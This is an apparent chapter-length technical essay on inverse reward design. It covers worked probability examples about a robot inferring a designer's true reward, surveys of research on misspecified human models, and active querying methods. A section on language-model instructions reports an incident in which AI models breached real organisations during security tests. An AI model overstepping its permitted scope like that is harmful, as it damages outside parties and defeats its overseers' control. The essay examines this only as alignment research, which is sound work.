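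Goodman and Stuhlmüller explain this with a model much like the one Rob uses for Alice. The speaker chooses among "none", "some" and "all", and favours the word from which a literal-minded listener would learn the most. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliably she picks the best word, as $\beta$ does for a designer picking a proxy. With their best-fitting value of 3.4, a speaker who knows that all three letters contain cheques would say "some" only about 2% of the time. A speaker who has opened only one letter doesn't know enough to say "all", so a listener learns nothing about the other two from her "some".

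The second experiment, which used number words and had 50 participants, shows that the inference can be partial. Laura looks at two of three letters and says that one has a cheque inside. Participants bet more on one cheque than on three, but not more on one than on two. Her statement implies that the other letter she opened was empty, which rules out three cheques, but the unopened letter could still contain a cheque or be empty. Rob should likewise learn about the grass that Alice watched it avoid, but not about the lava she never saw.

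Participants didn't fully accept the story's account of what Laura knew. After she had looked at one letter, they still bet an average of $27 that she knew exactly how many cheques there were, and after two letters they bet $35, perhaps because she might have found out in some other way. Goodman and Stuhlmüller first excluded the trials in which people's bets about her knowledge didn't fit the story, leaving 105 of 150 trials in the first experiment. They then analysed all the trials by adding a parameter for the probability that the speaker had complete knowledge, set from each participant's own bet. The model's predictions correlated with average bets at 0.96 in the first analysis and 0.95 in the second.

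Their added parameter plays the same role as $c$. These listeners had an easier task than Rob, because they interpreted familiar words with few alternatives, in stories that stated what the speaker had looked at. Still, they assigned probabilities to what the speaker might know, which inverse reward design doesn't do for the training environment.

### Putting the doubt into the inference

Rob can do the same. It lists several possible training environments $\tilde{M}_k$, gives each a probability, and averages the designer model over them:

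$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto P(w) \sum_k P(\tilde{M}_k)\, P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}_k)$$

Each term needs its own normalising constant, so the computation grows with the number of environments on the list.

The lava shortcut needs only two environments, one in which Alice considered the shortcut (probability $c$) and one in which she didn't. I again assume that she leaves the lava weight at 0 if she didn't consider it. At $c = 1$, Rob's probability that lava is dangerous was $3\times 10^{-43}$. At $c = 0.99$ it is 1.1%, and at $c = 0.9$ it is 10%. A 1% chance that Alice didn't consider the shortcut is enough to make a worst-5% planner return to the dirt path, since four lava cells at −50 each would total −200.

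The doubt also lets Rob use general knowledge. Suppose this knowledge makes Rob 99% sure at the start that lava is dangerous. With $c = 1$, Alice's zero overrides this completely. With $c = 0.9$, Rob remains 92% sure that lava is dangerous and infers from the zero that Alice probably overlooked the shortcut, with the probability that she considered it dropping from 90% to 7%.

No study supplies a value for $c$, so the makers have to estimate it for each kind of terrain. The estimate can be rough, but they should not set $c$ to exactly 1 just because the terrain appears on the map.

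### Instructions to language models

People mostly direct language models with written instructions rather than reward weights like Alice's. These instructions also leave cases out, and the model has to decide whether an omission was deliberate. The two leading developers that publish detailed rules for their models' behaviour both address this problem.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic generally favours judgement over strict rules, and wants Claude to find the best action in situations that rules might fail to anticipate. Anthropic applies the same approach to instructions from operators, the businesses that build products on Claude and give it standing instructions in a system prompt. When a conflict arises from an operator's "failure to anticipate certain situations", Claude should consider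 what the operator would most plausibly want.

Suppose an operator tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have wanted English whatever the user's language, or may have been thinking about tone and never imagined a French speaker. If the rest of the prompt doesn't show which the operator meant, Anthropic suggests that Claude might reply formally in both languages. This reply is acceptable on either reading, like a route that scores tolerably under every candidate reward.

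A prompt can also show what its author had in mind without mentioning the case that comes up. Anthropic considers a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. If the prompt sets Claude up as a coding assistant, Claude should probably hesitate and point to better sources. If it describes a general assistant, Claude should probably answer, perhaps with a note about safety. Neither prompt mentions nurses, but each product's purpose gives some idea of what its operator would have said.

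By contrast, Anthropic wants Claude to treat an odd instruction as deliberate. Its example is an airline that tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather, even if asked. A new employee would assume that the airline didn't want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays, and would comply. This resembles treating a non-default reward weight as a deliberate choice, since a ban on discussing the weather is unlikely to be accidental. Anthropic wants Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows.

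OpenAI wants more to be settled beforehand. Its *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow the intent of instructions as well as their wording. When a model is carrying out a task in the world and the user's goals are unclear, it should be cautious and minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. For instance, a model asked to clean up a mailbox might offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them.

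For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a scope of autonomy that the model and the user both understand, covering which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a fixed format that lists the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. This record would be the closest thing to a written list of the situations considered. The model must stay within the scope even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. It may never hack, deceive or acquire resources unless its instructions explicitly authorise it, so OpenAI effectively treats an omission as a prohibition for these actions.

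The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 revision of the Model Spec concern other matters, such as how models talk with teenagers and handle false premises.

Both companies recognise that inaction has drawbacks. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and OpenAI warns that users could learn to approve everything if the scope is so narrow that they must confirm trivial actions. For harmless requests, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards helping. For example, a customer service assistant for one software product can typically answer a general coding question, because the operator would probably want it to. The same omission therefore counts as permission when little can go wrong, but as a reason to hold back when a lot can. Similarly, the average-reward planner needed a higher $c$ to cross a cell with a possible penalty of 50 than one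 with a possible penalty of 10.

Interpreting instructions in this way makes a model harder to predict. Filan raised this concern about inverse reward design, comparing the text editor Emacs, which does exactly what he types, with Google, which tries to work out what he meant. Anthropic accepts this drawback, saying that judgement comes "at some expense of predictability". Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way.

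OpenAI also instructs its models to act as if side effects are real, even when the models are probably in a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured security tests. People who believe a test is sealed off have little reason to forbid attacks on outsiders, so a model shouldn't treat the lack of a prohibition as permission.

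## When the reward was tuned carelessly

A designer may consider exactly the terrain on the training map and still write a poor reward for it. Inverse reward design accounts for this only through the carefulness parameter $\beta$, which the robot's makers have to choose. If they set it too high, Rob becomes confident about trade-offs that Alice hardly checked, and if they set it too low, he stays unsure even about the ones she got right.

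### One choice between grass and a detour

In an invented example, each grass cell gives a reward of either −1 or −3, and Rob initially considers the two equally likely. On the training map, Rob can cross two grass cells or take a detour of four extra steps at −1 each. Crossing the grass beats the detour by 2 if each grass cell gives −1 and loses to it by 2 if each gives −3. Half of the proxies Alice could write send Rob over the grass, and the other half send it around. She writes one that sends it over the grass.

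A designer with carefulness $\beta$ chooses the grass path with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$ if grass is cheap, and $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$ if it is expensive. The odds that grass is cheap are therefore

$$\frac{1+e^{2\beta}}{1+e^{-2\beta}} = e^{2\beta}$$

With the same map and proxy, the probability Rob assigns to grass carrying only a small penalty falls from 98% at $\beta = 2$ to 62% at $\beta = 0.25$.

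Suppose Rob assumes $\beta = 2$ but Alice's real value is 0.25. Rob then expects her to pick the wrong route 1.8% of the time, but she picks it 38% of the time. After deployment, Rob comes to a lawn ten cells wide, and going around it takes 20 extra steps. Compared with going around, crossing gains 10 if the penalty for grass is low and loses 10 if it is high. A planner that averages over the worst 5% of cases scores the crossing at +2.8 with $\beta = 2$ and crosses, but scores it at −10 with $\beta = 0.25$ and goes around.

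Cautious planning gives so little protection here because it hedges only where the posterior is spread out, and the inflated $\beta$ has left almost no probability on grass having a large penalty. A robot that maximizes average reward can go wrong too. If the way around takes only 13 extra steps, crossing the grass either gains 3 or loses 17. Rob expects to gain 2.6 by crossing, but under the probabilities justified by how careful Alice really was, crossing loses 4.6 on average.

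An inflated $\beta$ doesn't make Rob less careful about lava, because lava's weight drops out of the inference whatever $\beta$ is. An experiment like Lavaland, which counts only contact with lava, could therefore miss the mistake almost completely.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes the same pattern for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. As the assumed $\beta$ rises, the posterior concentrates on a few rewards and the robot becomes less risk-averse, even if the most probable reward stays the same. The paper warns that a robot with too high a $\beta$ may overfit to people's mistakes. It favours underestimating $\beta$ over overestimating it, because the extra caution helps when people are careless and, under a uniform prior, the robot still behaves optimally when they are perfectly rational.

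In inverse reward design, setting $\beta$ too low can lose reward, because an unsure robot falls back on its reference point. Suppose the target is worth 12, and every route to it takes six steps and crosses three grass cells. The trip is worth +3 if the penalty for grass is small and −3 if it is large. With the initial state as its reference point and $\beta = 0.25$, the worst-5% planner never sets out. If Alice was careful and the penalty is small, Rob refuses a trip she wanted it to make.

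If the training feature counts are the reference point, a low $\beta$ makes Rob fall back on the route that the proxy produced in training, which here is the path over the grass. On a map like the training map, this path scores zero under both candidates, while the detour scores −2 if the penalty for grass is small and +2 if it is large. A worst-case planner therefore takes the grass path, even at $\beta = 0$, when Rob assumes that Alice picked her proxy at random. Someone who lowers $\beta$ because they distrust the designer should also change the reference point, or the robot will keep copying the behaviour that the designer's proxy produced.

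Assuming the correct level of rationality isn't always best, either. Jeon and colleagues simulated people choosing which kind of feedback to give a robot, and varied how rational the robot assumed this choice was. The robot that assumed the true level didn't always have the lowest expected regret, meaning the reward it loses by acting on its beliefs instead of the truth.

### Counting one decision five times

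A robot can become overconfident even with the right $\beta$ if it credits the designer with more checking than she did. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* has a formula for a designer who writes a single reward for $N$ training environments:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}_i)$$

Taking the product over environments assumes that Alice chose the same proxy afresh in each one. Suppose she tuned her reward on one map, and a colleague later added four similar maps to the log because the reward "works there too". Each map multiplies the odds of cheap grass by $e^{2\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the four extra maps raise Rob's confidence from 62% to 92%, although Alice has looked at nothing new. Raising $\beta$ to 1.25 with only the original map would have the same effect.

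| Assumed $\beta$ | Cheap grass, one map | Crossing the lawn, worst 5% | Cheap grass, five maps | Crossing the lawn, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | −10 | 92% | −10 |
| 0.5 | 73% | −10 | 99.3% | +7.3 |
| 2 | 98% | +2.8 | almost 100% | +10 |

The table is for the lawn that takes 20 steps to go around. At $\beta = 0.5$, the four extra maps alone are enough to make a cautious robot cross the lawn.

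Under the original model, Rob can instead treat the five maps as one environment in which it starts on a randomly chosen map. Alice's choice then depends on her average reward over the maps, and the odds stay at $e^{2\beta}$ even if she inspected all five. Which version fits better depends on whether her mistakes become rarer as she adds maps. They probably don't if every map poses the same trade-off, because she is likely to misjudge it the same way each time. If the maps pose different trade-offs and she looked at them, Rob should count each one as separate evidence.

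A user can also give each map its own $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. It lowers $\beta$ for choices it expects to be less reliable, so they count for less. Alice's five near-identical maps could split a $\beta$ of 0.25 into 0.05 each, which brings Rob back to 62%.

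### Mistakes that β cannot describe

In the designer model, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a "relatively simple error model", serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones, and errors lean in no particular direction. Some ordinary kinds of carelessness don't follow this pattern.

Alice may have copied her reward from another project. It then reflects someone else's wishes and someone else's maps, and her own care has no bearing on it. Setting $\beta$ to zero would be right if Rob knew about the copying, but it would waste the evidence if she had written the reward herself. Rob can instead assign a probability to copying. Suppose this is 20%, and a copied reward is equally likely to produce either route. Even if Alice never makes mistakes of her own, Rob's confidence that grass is cheap can't rise above

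$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 90\%$$

Adding similar maps doesn't raise this limit, because a single act of copying explains the behaviour on all of them.

A designer may also stop tuning when the result is good enough. Suppose Alice accepts the first proxy whose route falls no more than 3 points short of the best. Either route is then acceptable to her whatever the true penalty for grass, so her choice leaves Rob at 50%. Yet she would never accept a route that fell 20 points short. No single $\beta$ can describe both her indifference to small losses and her refusal of large ones. A user who noticed that she never makes large blunders might set $\beta$ to 2, and Rob would then be 98% confident in what he inferred from a choice to which she was indifferent. Her choice also depends on where she starts tuning. If she began with no penalty for grass, she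 would always end up with the grass path.

Alice may instead be wrong about what the robot will learn. Suppose her trial robot stopped training before it discovered the path over the grass. She watched it take the detour and was satisfied. The finished Rob plans better, finds the grass path under the same weights, and treats that path as the behaviour she chose. At $\beta = 2$ it is 98% sure that grass carries a small penalty. If the inference had used the detour she watched, and the other proxies had still split evenly between the routes, Rob would have been 98% sure that grass carries a large penalty. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the wrong conclusion but can't reverse it. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study often designed rewards that suited one learning algorithm and failed with another, which suggests that this danger is real.

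If the designer has a systematic bias, tuning more carefully can make things worse. Suppose Alice always underestimates the penalty for damaging grass by half. If the true penalty is 3, she sees 1.5, and the grass path looks better than the detour by 1. At $\beta = 2$ she chooses it 88% of the time when the penalty is high and over 99% when it is low. A robot that knew about her bias would be 53% sure that the penalty is low, while Rob is 98% sure. As $\beta$ grows, she follows her mistaken view more closely, until she chooses the grass path every time and the proxy carries no information about the penalty. Testing on more maps with the same trade-off wouldn't help, because she would make the same mistake on each.

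### Experiments with wrong models of people

Most research on this problem concerns robots that learn from demonstrations. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases. They compared a robot that was given each person's bias with one that always assumed the exponential model with $\beta = 10$. The wrong assumption reduced the accuracy of the inference far more than the biases did. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond the few steps she considered. The robot using the exponential model inferred that the nearby reward couldn't be much worse than the other. A designer who watches only the first few seconds of each run could mislead Rob in the same way.

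In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in a robot's model of a person can produce a very large error in the reward it infers. But the proof requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe. In their illustration, her chance of choosing something very close to the observed action is inflated by a factor of a billion. They think such cases are unlikely in practice.

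Their more hopeful result assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred weights is then at most a constant times the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, they simulated people who overestimated their control over events, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. They also trained a model on landings by ten real people. Smaller errors in the human model consistently went with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

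This is less reassuring for a robot that reads a written reward. The bound applies to the robot's single best estimate, averaged over many possible sets of demonstrations. In the grass example, the best estimate is that grass carries a small penalty at every $\beta$ above zero, so a wrong $\beta$ doesn't change it. But a wrong $\beta$ does distort Rob's confidence, which a cautious planner depends on and the bound doesn't measure.

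The same caveat applies to a result in favour of the exponential model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors a robot can make about a person and still rank every policy correctly. With the exponential model, a wrong $\beta$ does no harm because it only rescales the inferred reward, but any other error can make the ranking wrong. If the robot needs only the best policy, the model works for any person who takes the best actions most often. These results assume unlimited data, so the robot can see how often the person takes each action. Rob sees only one proxy, so his assumption about $\beta$ determines how much he infers from it.

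Skalse and Abate also show that if the standard models use a wrong discount factor, or a wrong account of how actions change the environment, the robot can't be relied on to recover exactly the right best policies. They expect small errors to produce roughly the right policies, but leave that case open. This warning does apply to written rewards, because Rob has to reproduce what Alice's trial robot did, and a different discount factor can produce a different route.

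### Rewards the designer could not have written

People can choose only among the options they notice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never saw the cheaper ones beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she prefers flashy packaging and fewer peanuts.

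One experiment tested robots that were wrong about which options a person had, using four grid worlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and the robot interpreted her choice as if she had picked from a different list of routes. The robot's regret was the true reward it lost compared with a robot that knew her real options. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake. In one pair of cases, one list contained every route on the other, and the best route was on both. The harm when the robot's list was too short exactly equaled the benefit when it was too long.

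The worst failures occurred when the person couldn't choose the best route and the robot's list of her options was also incomplete. Average regret was then 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, compared with an average of 0.23 when the list included all her options. A person with only bad routes available picks the least bad. If the robot assumes she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, it may infer that she wants long routes and plenty of lava, when she wants the opposite.

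Freedman and colleagues include written rewards among the forms of feedback whose options are unstated, so the problem applies directly to Alice. Suppose her tuning software has a slider for the grass penalty that stops at 1.5. The detour is better only if the penalty exceeds 2, so every reward she can write sends Rob over the grass, and her choice doesn't show how large the true penalty is. Rob still thinks that half the rewards available to her lead to the detour, so at $\beta = 2$ he is 98% sure that the true penalty is low. If he believed that nine in ten led over the grass, he would be 88% sure.

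They suggest that assuming a long list of options may lead to milder errors. This doesn't help with Alice's slider, because the detour proxies Rob imagines cause his false confidence. He needs to know the slider's range.

### Was the designer trying to teach?

A designer may write a reward to get good behaviour in training, or to tell the robot something about what she wants. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the same distinction in demonstrations. Someone who doesn't mind grass may walk on either grass or pavement, but if she is teaching a robot, she will walk on the grass to show that it's allowed. A robot that expects teaching therefore treats walking on the pavement as strong evidence that grass is forbidden. If the person wasn't teaching, the robot has read too much into her choice, much as Rob does when $\beta$ is too high.

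Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff, the robot never does better when it wrongly expects the person to teach than when it wrongly expects them not to. They then tested robots on demonstrations from 60 people in a grid world with three colours of tile, each safe or dangerous. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus if it succeeded. Even with these participants, the robot that expected no teaching did slightly better, although the difference wasn't significant. About 30% of these participants behaved more like people who weren't teaching.

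The theorem covers written rewards because the designer and the robot share a goal, but the experiment doesn't cover them. Inverse reward design already makes the safer assumption that Alice chose her weights for the behaviour they produce.

Milli and Dragan also found that a more accurate model of people can make a robot worse at inferring what they want. In a small example with nine observations, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but gives the true causes of that behaviour a joint probability of only 12.5%, compared with 14.8% under the poorer predictor. (The paper prints an extra factor in the second probability, which would reverse the comparison.) Anyone choosing $\beta$ should therefore test how well the robot recovers known rewards, as well as how well it predicts what designers write.

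### Estimating how careful the designer was

A single proxy usually can't reveal $\beta$. In the grass example, the chance that Alice writes a proxy leading over the grass, averaged over cheap and expensive grass, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{2\beta}}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

This is the same for every $\beta$, so the proxy gives no evidence of how careful she was. Also, doubling $\beta$ and halving every candidate's weights leaves the model unchanged, so $\beta = 2$ has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

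Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a broader obstacle, Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorems for robots that learn both a person's reward and how she makes decisions from a single stream of data. If such a robot favours the simplest joint explanation, there will always be degenerate solutions that fit the data but misrepresent the person.

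Prior knowledge can help Rob detect carelessness. If Rob had started out 90% sure that crossing grass carries a large penalty, a designer with $\beta = 0.25$ would be 3.5 times as likely as one with $\beta = 2$ to choose a proxy that favors crossing it. A surprising reward is therefore some evidence of carelessness, though Alice might just have unusual wishes.

The record of the designer's tuning is more useful, because a user can plan on the training map with every reward she tried and see which routes they produce. If every route crosses the grass, she never compared the grass path with the detour, however many times she changed the weights. If only steps and grass matter, and less of each is better, a training route that is both longer and grassier than another is a clear mistake. If she raised the grass penalty from zero and stopped at 2.1, just past the point where the route changes,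 she probably settled for the first acceptable result. The user should also check whether the weights match an older project's, and whether the finished robot trained for longer than the one she watched.

To estimate $\beta$, the makers need tasks for which they know the true reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on such tasks, and describes earlier work that used them to estimate people's $\beta$ from demonstrations. The makers could give Alice ten small design tasks, each with two routes whose true rewards differ by 2 points. If she wrote a reward for the better route in eight of them, the estimate would be $\ln(8/2)/2$, or about 0.7. With only ten tasks, a 95% interval for her success rate runs from 44% to 97%, which allows any $\beta$ from zero to about 1.8.

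A designer may also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods that model people's mistakes assume their behaviour stays fixed over time, and instead studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning. If Alice wrote her reward in her first week, tests of her a year later will probably overestimate how carefully she tuned it.

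The makers can let Rob consider more than one value of $\beta$. If he gives equal probability to $\beta = 0.25$ and $\beta = 2$, he assigns an 80% probability to grass having a small penalty. Even a 10% chance that $\beta$ is 0.25 leaves a 5.4% probability that the penalty is large, enough to make the worst-5% planner go around the ten-cell lawn.

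## Separate rewards for each environment, and questions to the designer

If Rob's makers doubt what Alice considered or how carefully she tuned her reward, they can ask her to write more rewards or let Rob ask her questions. Both take up her time, but her answers can reveal pots of gold as well as lava, and a robot that just avoids the unknown wouldn't discover either.

### One reward for each map

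A designer who needs a single reward to work on several maps often fixes one map and breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* proposes independent reward design, in which she writes a separate proxy for each map and the robot infers a true reward that could lie behind all of them. Rob multiplies the likelihoods of the proxies:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, \tilde{M}_i)$$

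This product overcounts the evidence when Alice has made only one decision, but here she makes one on every map.

Suppose a second map has gravel where the first has grass. One route takes six steps and crosses four gravel cells, and the other takes ten steps on dirt. Alice gives grass −2 and gravel zero on the lawn map, and gives gravel −2 and grass zero on the gravel map. If Rob averaged her weights, grass and gravel would get −1 each. Both routes would then score −10 on either map, and Rob would have no preference, even though Alice chose the dirt path twice. The inference avoids this problem because the gravel weight doesn't affect the scores on the lawn map, and the grass weight doesn't affect them on the gravel map. With $\beta = 0.5$, Rob becomes 88% sure that she minds grass, 88% sure that she minds gravel, and 78% sure that she minds both.

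A single reward with −2 for both terrains would produce the same two routes. The advantage of separate rewards is that Alice handles one trade-off at a time, so she is more likely to get it right. The procedure therefore mainly reduces careless tuning, but Alice has to design a reward for each map. It doesn't help with lava if none of the maps contains any.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* tested this on people recruited online. In a grid world, 30 participants used sliders to set the weights for five maps, first one map at a time and then for all five together. The experimenters then measured regret on 100 new maps. Another 60 people set weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret than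 designing one reward for all the environments together.

Some of that gain might have come from the inference, since the robot took the single reward literally but inferred a posterior from the separate ones. The experimenters therefore also ran the inference on the single reward. This lowered regret in the grid world, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

Three follow-up studies in the grid world, with 80 people each, tested when separate rewards help. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains, the trade-off is trivial under either method, and with all five, each map is about as complicated as the whole set. Separate rewards also led to lower regret whether people had three, five, seven or nine maps, but the time saving was significant only with five maps. Across the follow-ups, the average gains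 were smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret.

People took longer to write rewards for maps on which few weightings produced the right route, but those rewards worked better on new maps. Rob learns less from a map that is easy to tune for, because many different true rewards would have led to the same route.

All these participants could see the path they had to reproduce. The experimenters displayed it so that people would agree on what a good path was, but it also let them check their work. Alice has no target path, so she has to decide for herself whether a path is good, and she might accept a poor one or fail to look at it. The studies show that separate maps make it easier to find weights for a known path, but not that designers judge paths better one map at a time.

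There is also a theoretical reason to prefer more maps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of evidence narrow down the reward more than either alone, as long as each rules out rewards that the other allows. Most kinds of feedback from a single environment appear to leave similar ambiguities, so the paper suggests collecting evidence from several environments.

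### Asking her to choose between rewards

Even if Alice gives Rob a separate reward for every map, he learns only which behaviour she likes best on each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates this with an assistant that books flights. Alice tunes its reward until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Later it buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid extra to avoid.

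In this method, the assistant offers Alice a small set of rewards, called a query, and asks which leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. One query contains a reward that picks a $6 overnight flight and another that picks an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but she prefers the second. If the flights are otherwise alike, the assistant learns that avoiding a night in the air is worth at least $2 to her.

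Several comparisons between second-rate proxies can reveal more than a single choice of the best one. A perfect designer who picks her favourite of four proxies gives one of four possible answers, but by comparing them in pairs she can eventually reveal which of the 24 possible rankings is hers.

To pick a query, the robot calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer:

$$\text{information} = H[\tilde{w}] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[\tilde{w} \mid w]\big]$$

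Here $\tilde{w}$ is the reward she will choose and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is Rob's uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if Rob knew her true reward, because she sometimes makes mistakes.

Say Rob is 88% sure that Alice minds about grass, has no idea whether she minds about gravel, and can ask about either with two routes whose true rewards differ by four points. With $\beta = 0.5$, the figures in bits are:

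| Query | Uncertainty about her answer | Part due to mistakes | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass or dirt path | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gravel or dirt path | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Two routes she values equally | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Rob asks about gravel. If it looked only at the first column, it might waste a question on two routes she would choose between at random.

For longer queries, the robot adds one reward at a time, choosing the one that most increases the expected information. In simulation, this worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries. The robot can also fix most of the weights and let the designer adjust the rest with sliders.

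*Active Inverse Reward Design* tested the method only on simulated designers. After as few as five small queries, chosen at random, the robot had lower regret in new environments than one whose designer repeatedly chose from all 10,000 rewards. Large queries did better at first because they quickly identify the best behaviour, but small queries did better later. Choosing queries for how informative they were, rather than at random, improved the results further. The simulated designers had a $\beta$ of 0.5 and the robot assumed the same value, so the results don't show how well the method works when the robot assumes the wrong $\beta$.

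Queries do remove one error. Rob wrote the list of options, so Rob knows what Alice could have chosen, which wasn't the case when her slider stopped at 1.5. The list is short, so the normalising constant is quick to compute. Rob can also ask about terrain that a robot following Alice's own proxy would never visit. If lava lies only on a thirty-step loop, Rob can offer one reward whose best route is the loop and another whose best route is an equally long dirt road.

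If there is no lava anywhere on the map, no query can help, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* lists this as a limitation.

### Showing her a new map

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let the robot choose the environment instead of the options. Some situations in which a reward fails turn up only after deployment, and He and Dragan's system looks for them during development:

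1. The designer writes a proxy for the first environment.
2. The robot computes its posterior over true rewards.
3. It samples candidate environments from a large development set and estimates how much her reward for each would reduce the entropy of the posterior.
4. It shows her the most informative one, and she revises her proxy. She can write a reward for the new environment alone or one that works in all the environments so far.
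5. The robot updates its posterior and returns to step 3.

For a candidate environment $M$, the quantity in step 3 is

$$f(M) = H[w \mid \text{proxies so far}] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[w \mid \text{proxies so far and her proxy for } M]\big]$$

To save computation, He and Dragan assume in this step that the designer would answer with the true reward, and they plan only one question ahead.

Alice's lawn shows why this rule tends to find failures. Rob knows from her first two maps that the penalty for a grass cell is between 1 and 2.5 times the penalty for a step. If he considers every value in that range equally likely and assumes that she chooses perfectly, a new map with four grass cells and a detour of two extra steps would be useless. She would cross the grass only if the penalty were below 0.5, which he has already ruled out. A detour of seven extra steps would split the range in half at 1.75.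 Alice's proxy has a penalty of 2 and sends Rob around the grass, which is wrong if the true penalty is in the lower half. Her proxy therefore has an even chance of failing on the most informative map.

He and Dragan tested the system on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weighted features. The development set contained 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones, and the deployment set 91,000. With simulated designers, the environments the system chose led to lower regret than random environments did, and lower than those a simple formula rated hardest because the other cars and the cones were closest. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the current reward made the car crash.

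The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They had no known true reward to compare against, so they counted violations in the deployment set, such as collisions, leaving the road and braking too hard. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the system chose the environments. The experts also saw failures that no violation test would catch, such as a car that narrowly missed another.

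Finding each new environment took four minutes of computing. The system considered 500 possible rewards in each of 64 candidate environments, which makes 32,000 planning problems. The simulator that He and Dragan used could plan in batches, which let them solve about 158 problems a second. Solving them one at a time, at 2.6 a second, would have taken about three and a half hours for each new environment.

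This procedure makes the coverage assumption true, because the robot's makers show the designer each new environment and record her response. For the pond that Alice never inspected, they could show her a map on which Rob starts beside the water. Alice would still have to watch the run and think about its consequences.

### Questions from the field

A development set can be incomplete, so Liampas's robot stores the environments it encounters during deployment until it has a batch. It then chooses five rewards and asks the designer which one works best in each environment of the batch. Until the designer answers, the robot plans cautiously, with the timidity described earlier.

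In his simulations on small grids, the robot identified the true reward after 30 answers when each batch had five environments and five queries. With ten environments per batch, it needed only ten answers, all to the same query. When all the questions concerned a single environment, it came close after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward, because one environment couldn't reveal every weight.

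Liampas also introduced new features with each batch, as if Rob had arrived in Hawaii halfway through. The robot then needed about 40 answers. Of these experiments, this one is closest to Alice's problem, though the robot already had a feature for each new terrain, and simulated designers gave all the answers.

The designer has to answer every query once per environment, which is a lot of work for large batches. Liampas tried asking for one answer per batch instead, but the posterior did not converge to a single reward. A reward can be the best option in some environments and the worst in others, so a single answer for the whole batch is ambiguous.

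His method covers the situations the robot has encountered, which no simulator is guaranteed to include. However, Rob must encounter the lava before anyone asks Alice about it.

### Careless answers

Alice can be as careless with her answers as with her reward. In the earlier choice between crossing two grass cells and walking four extra steps, where grass costs either 1 or 3 a cell, she picks the wrong route 38% of the time if $\beta = 0.25$. If Rob knows this error rate and keeps asking the same question, it needs about 32 answers on average to become 98% sure of the grass cost, compared with one answer if $\beta = 2$.

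Asking a better question helps more than repeating the same one. On the lawn that is ten cells wide, where the detour takes 20 extra steps, she loses 10 points instead of 2 if she chooses the wrong route. The model predicts that she will choose correctly 92% of the time even at $\beta = 0.25$, and two answers that agree make Rob more than 99% sure. This works only if she makes fewer mistakes when a mistake loses more points, and asking again doesn't correct a systematic bias.

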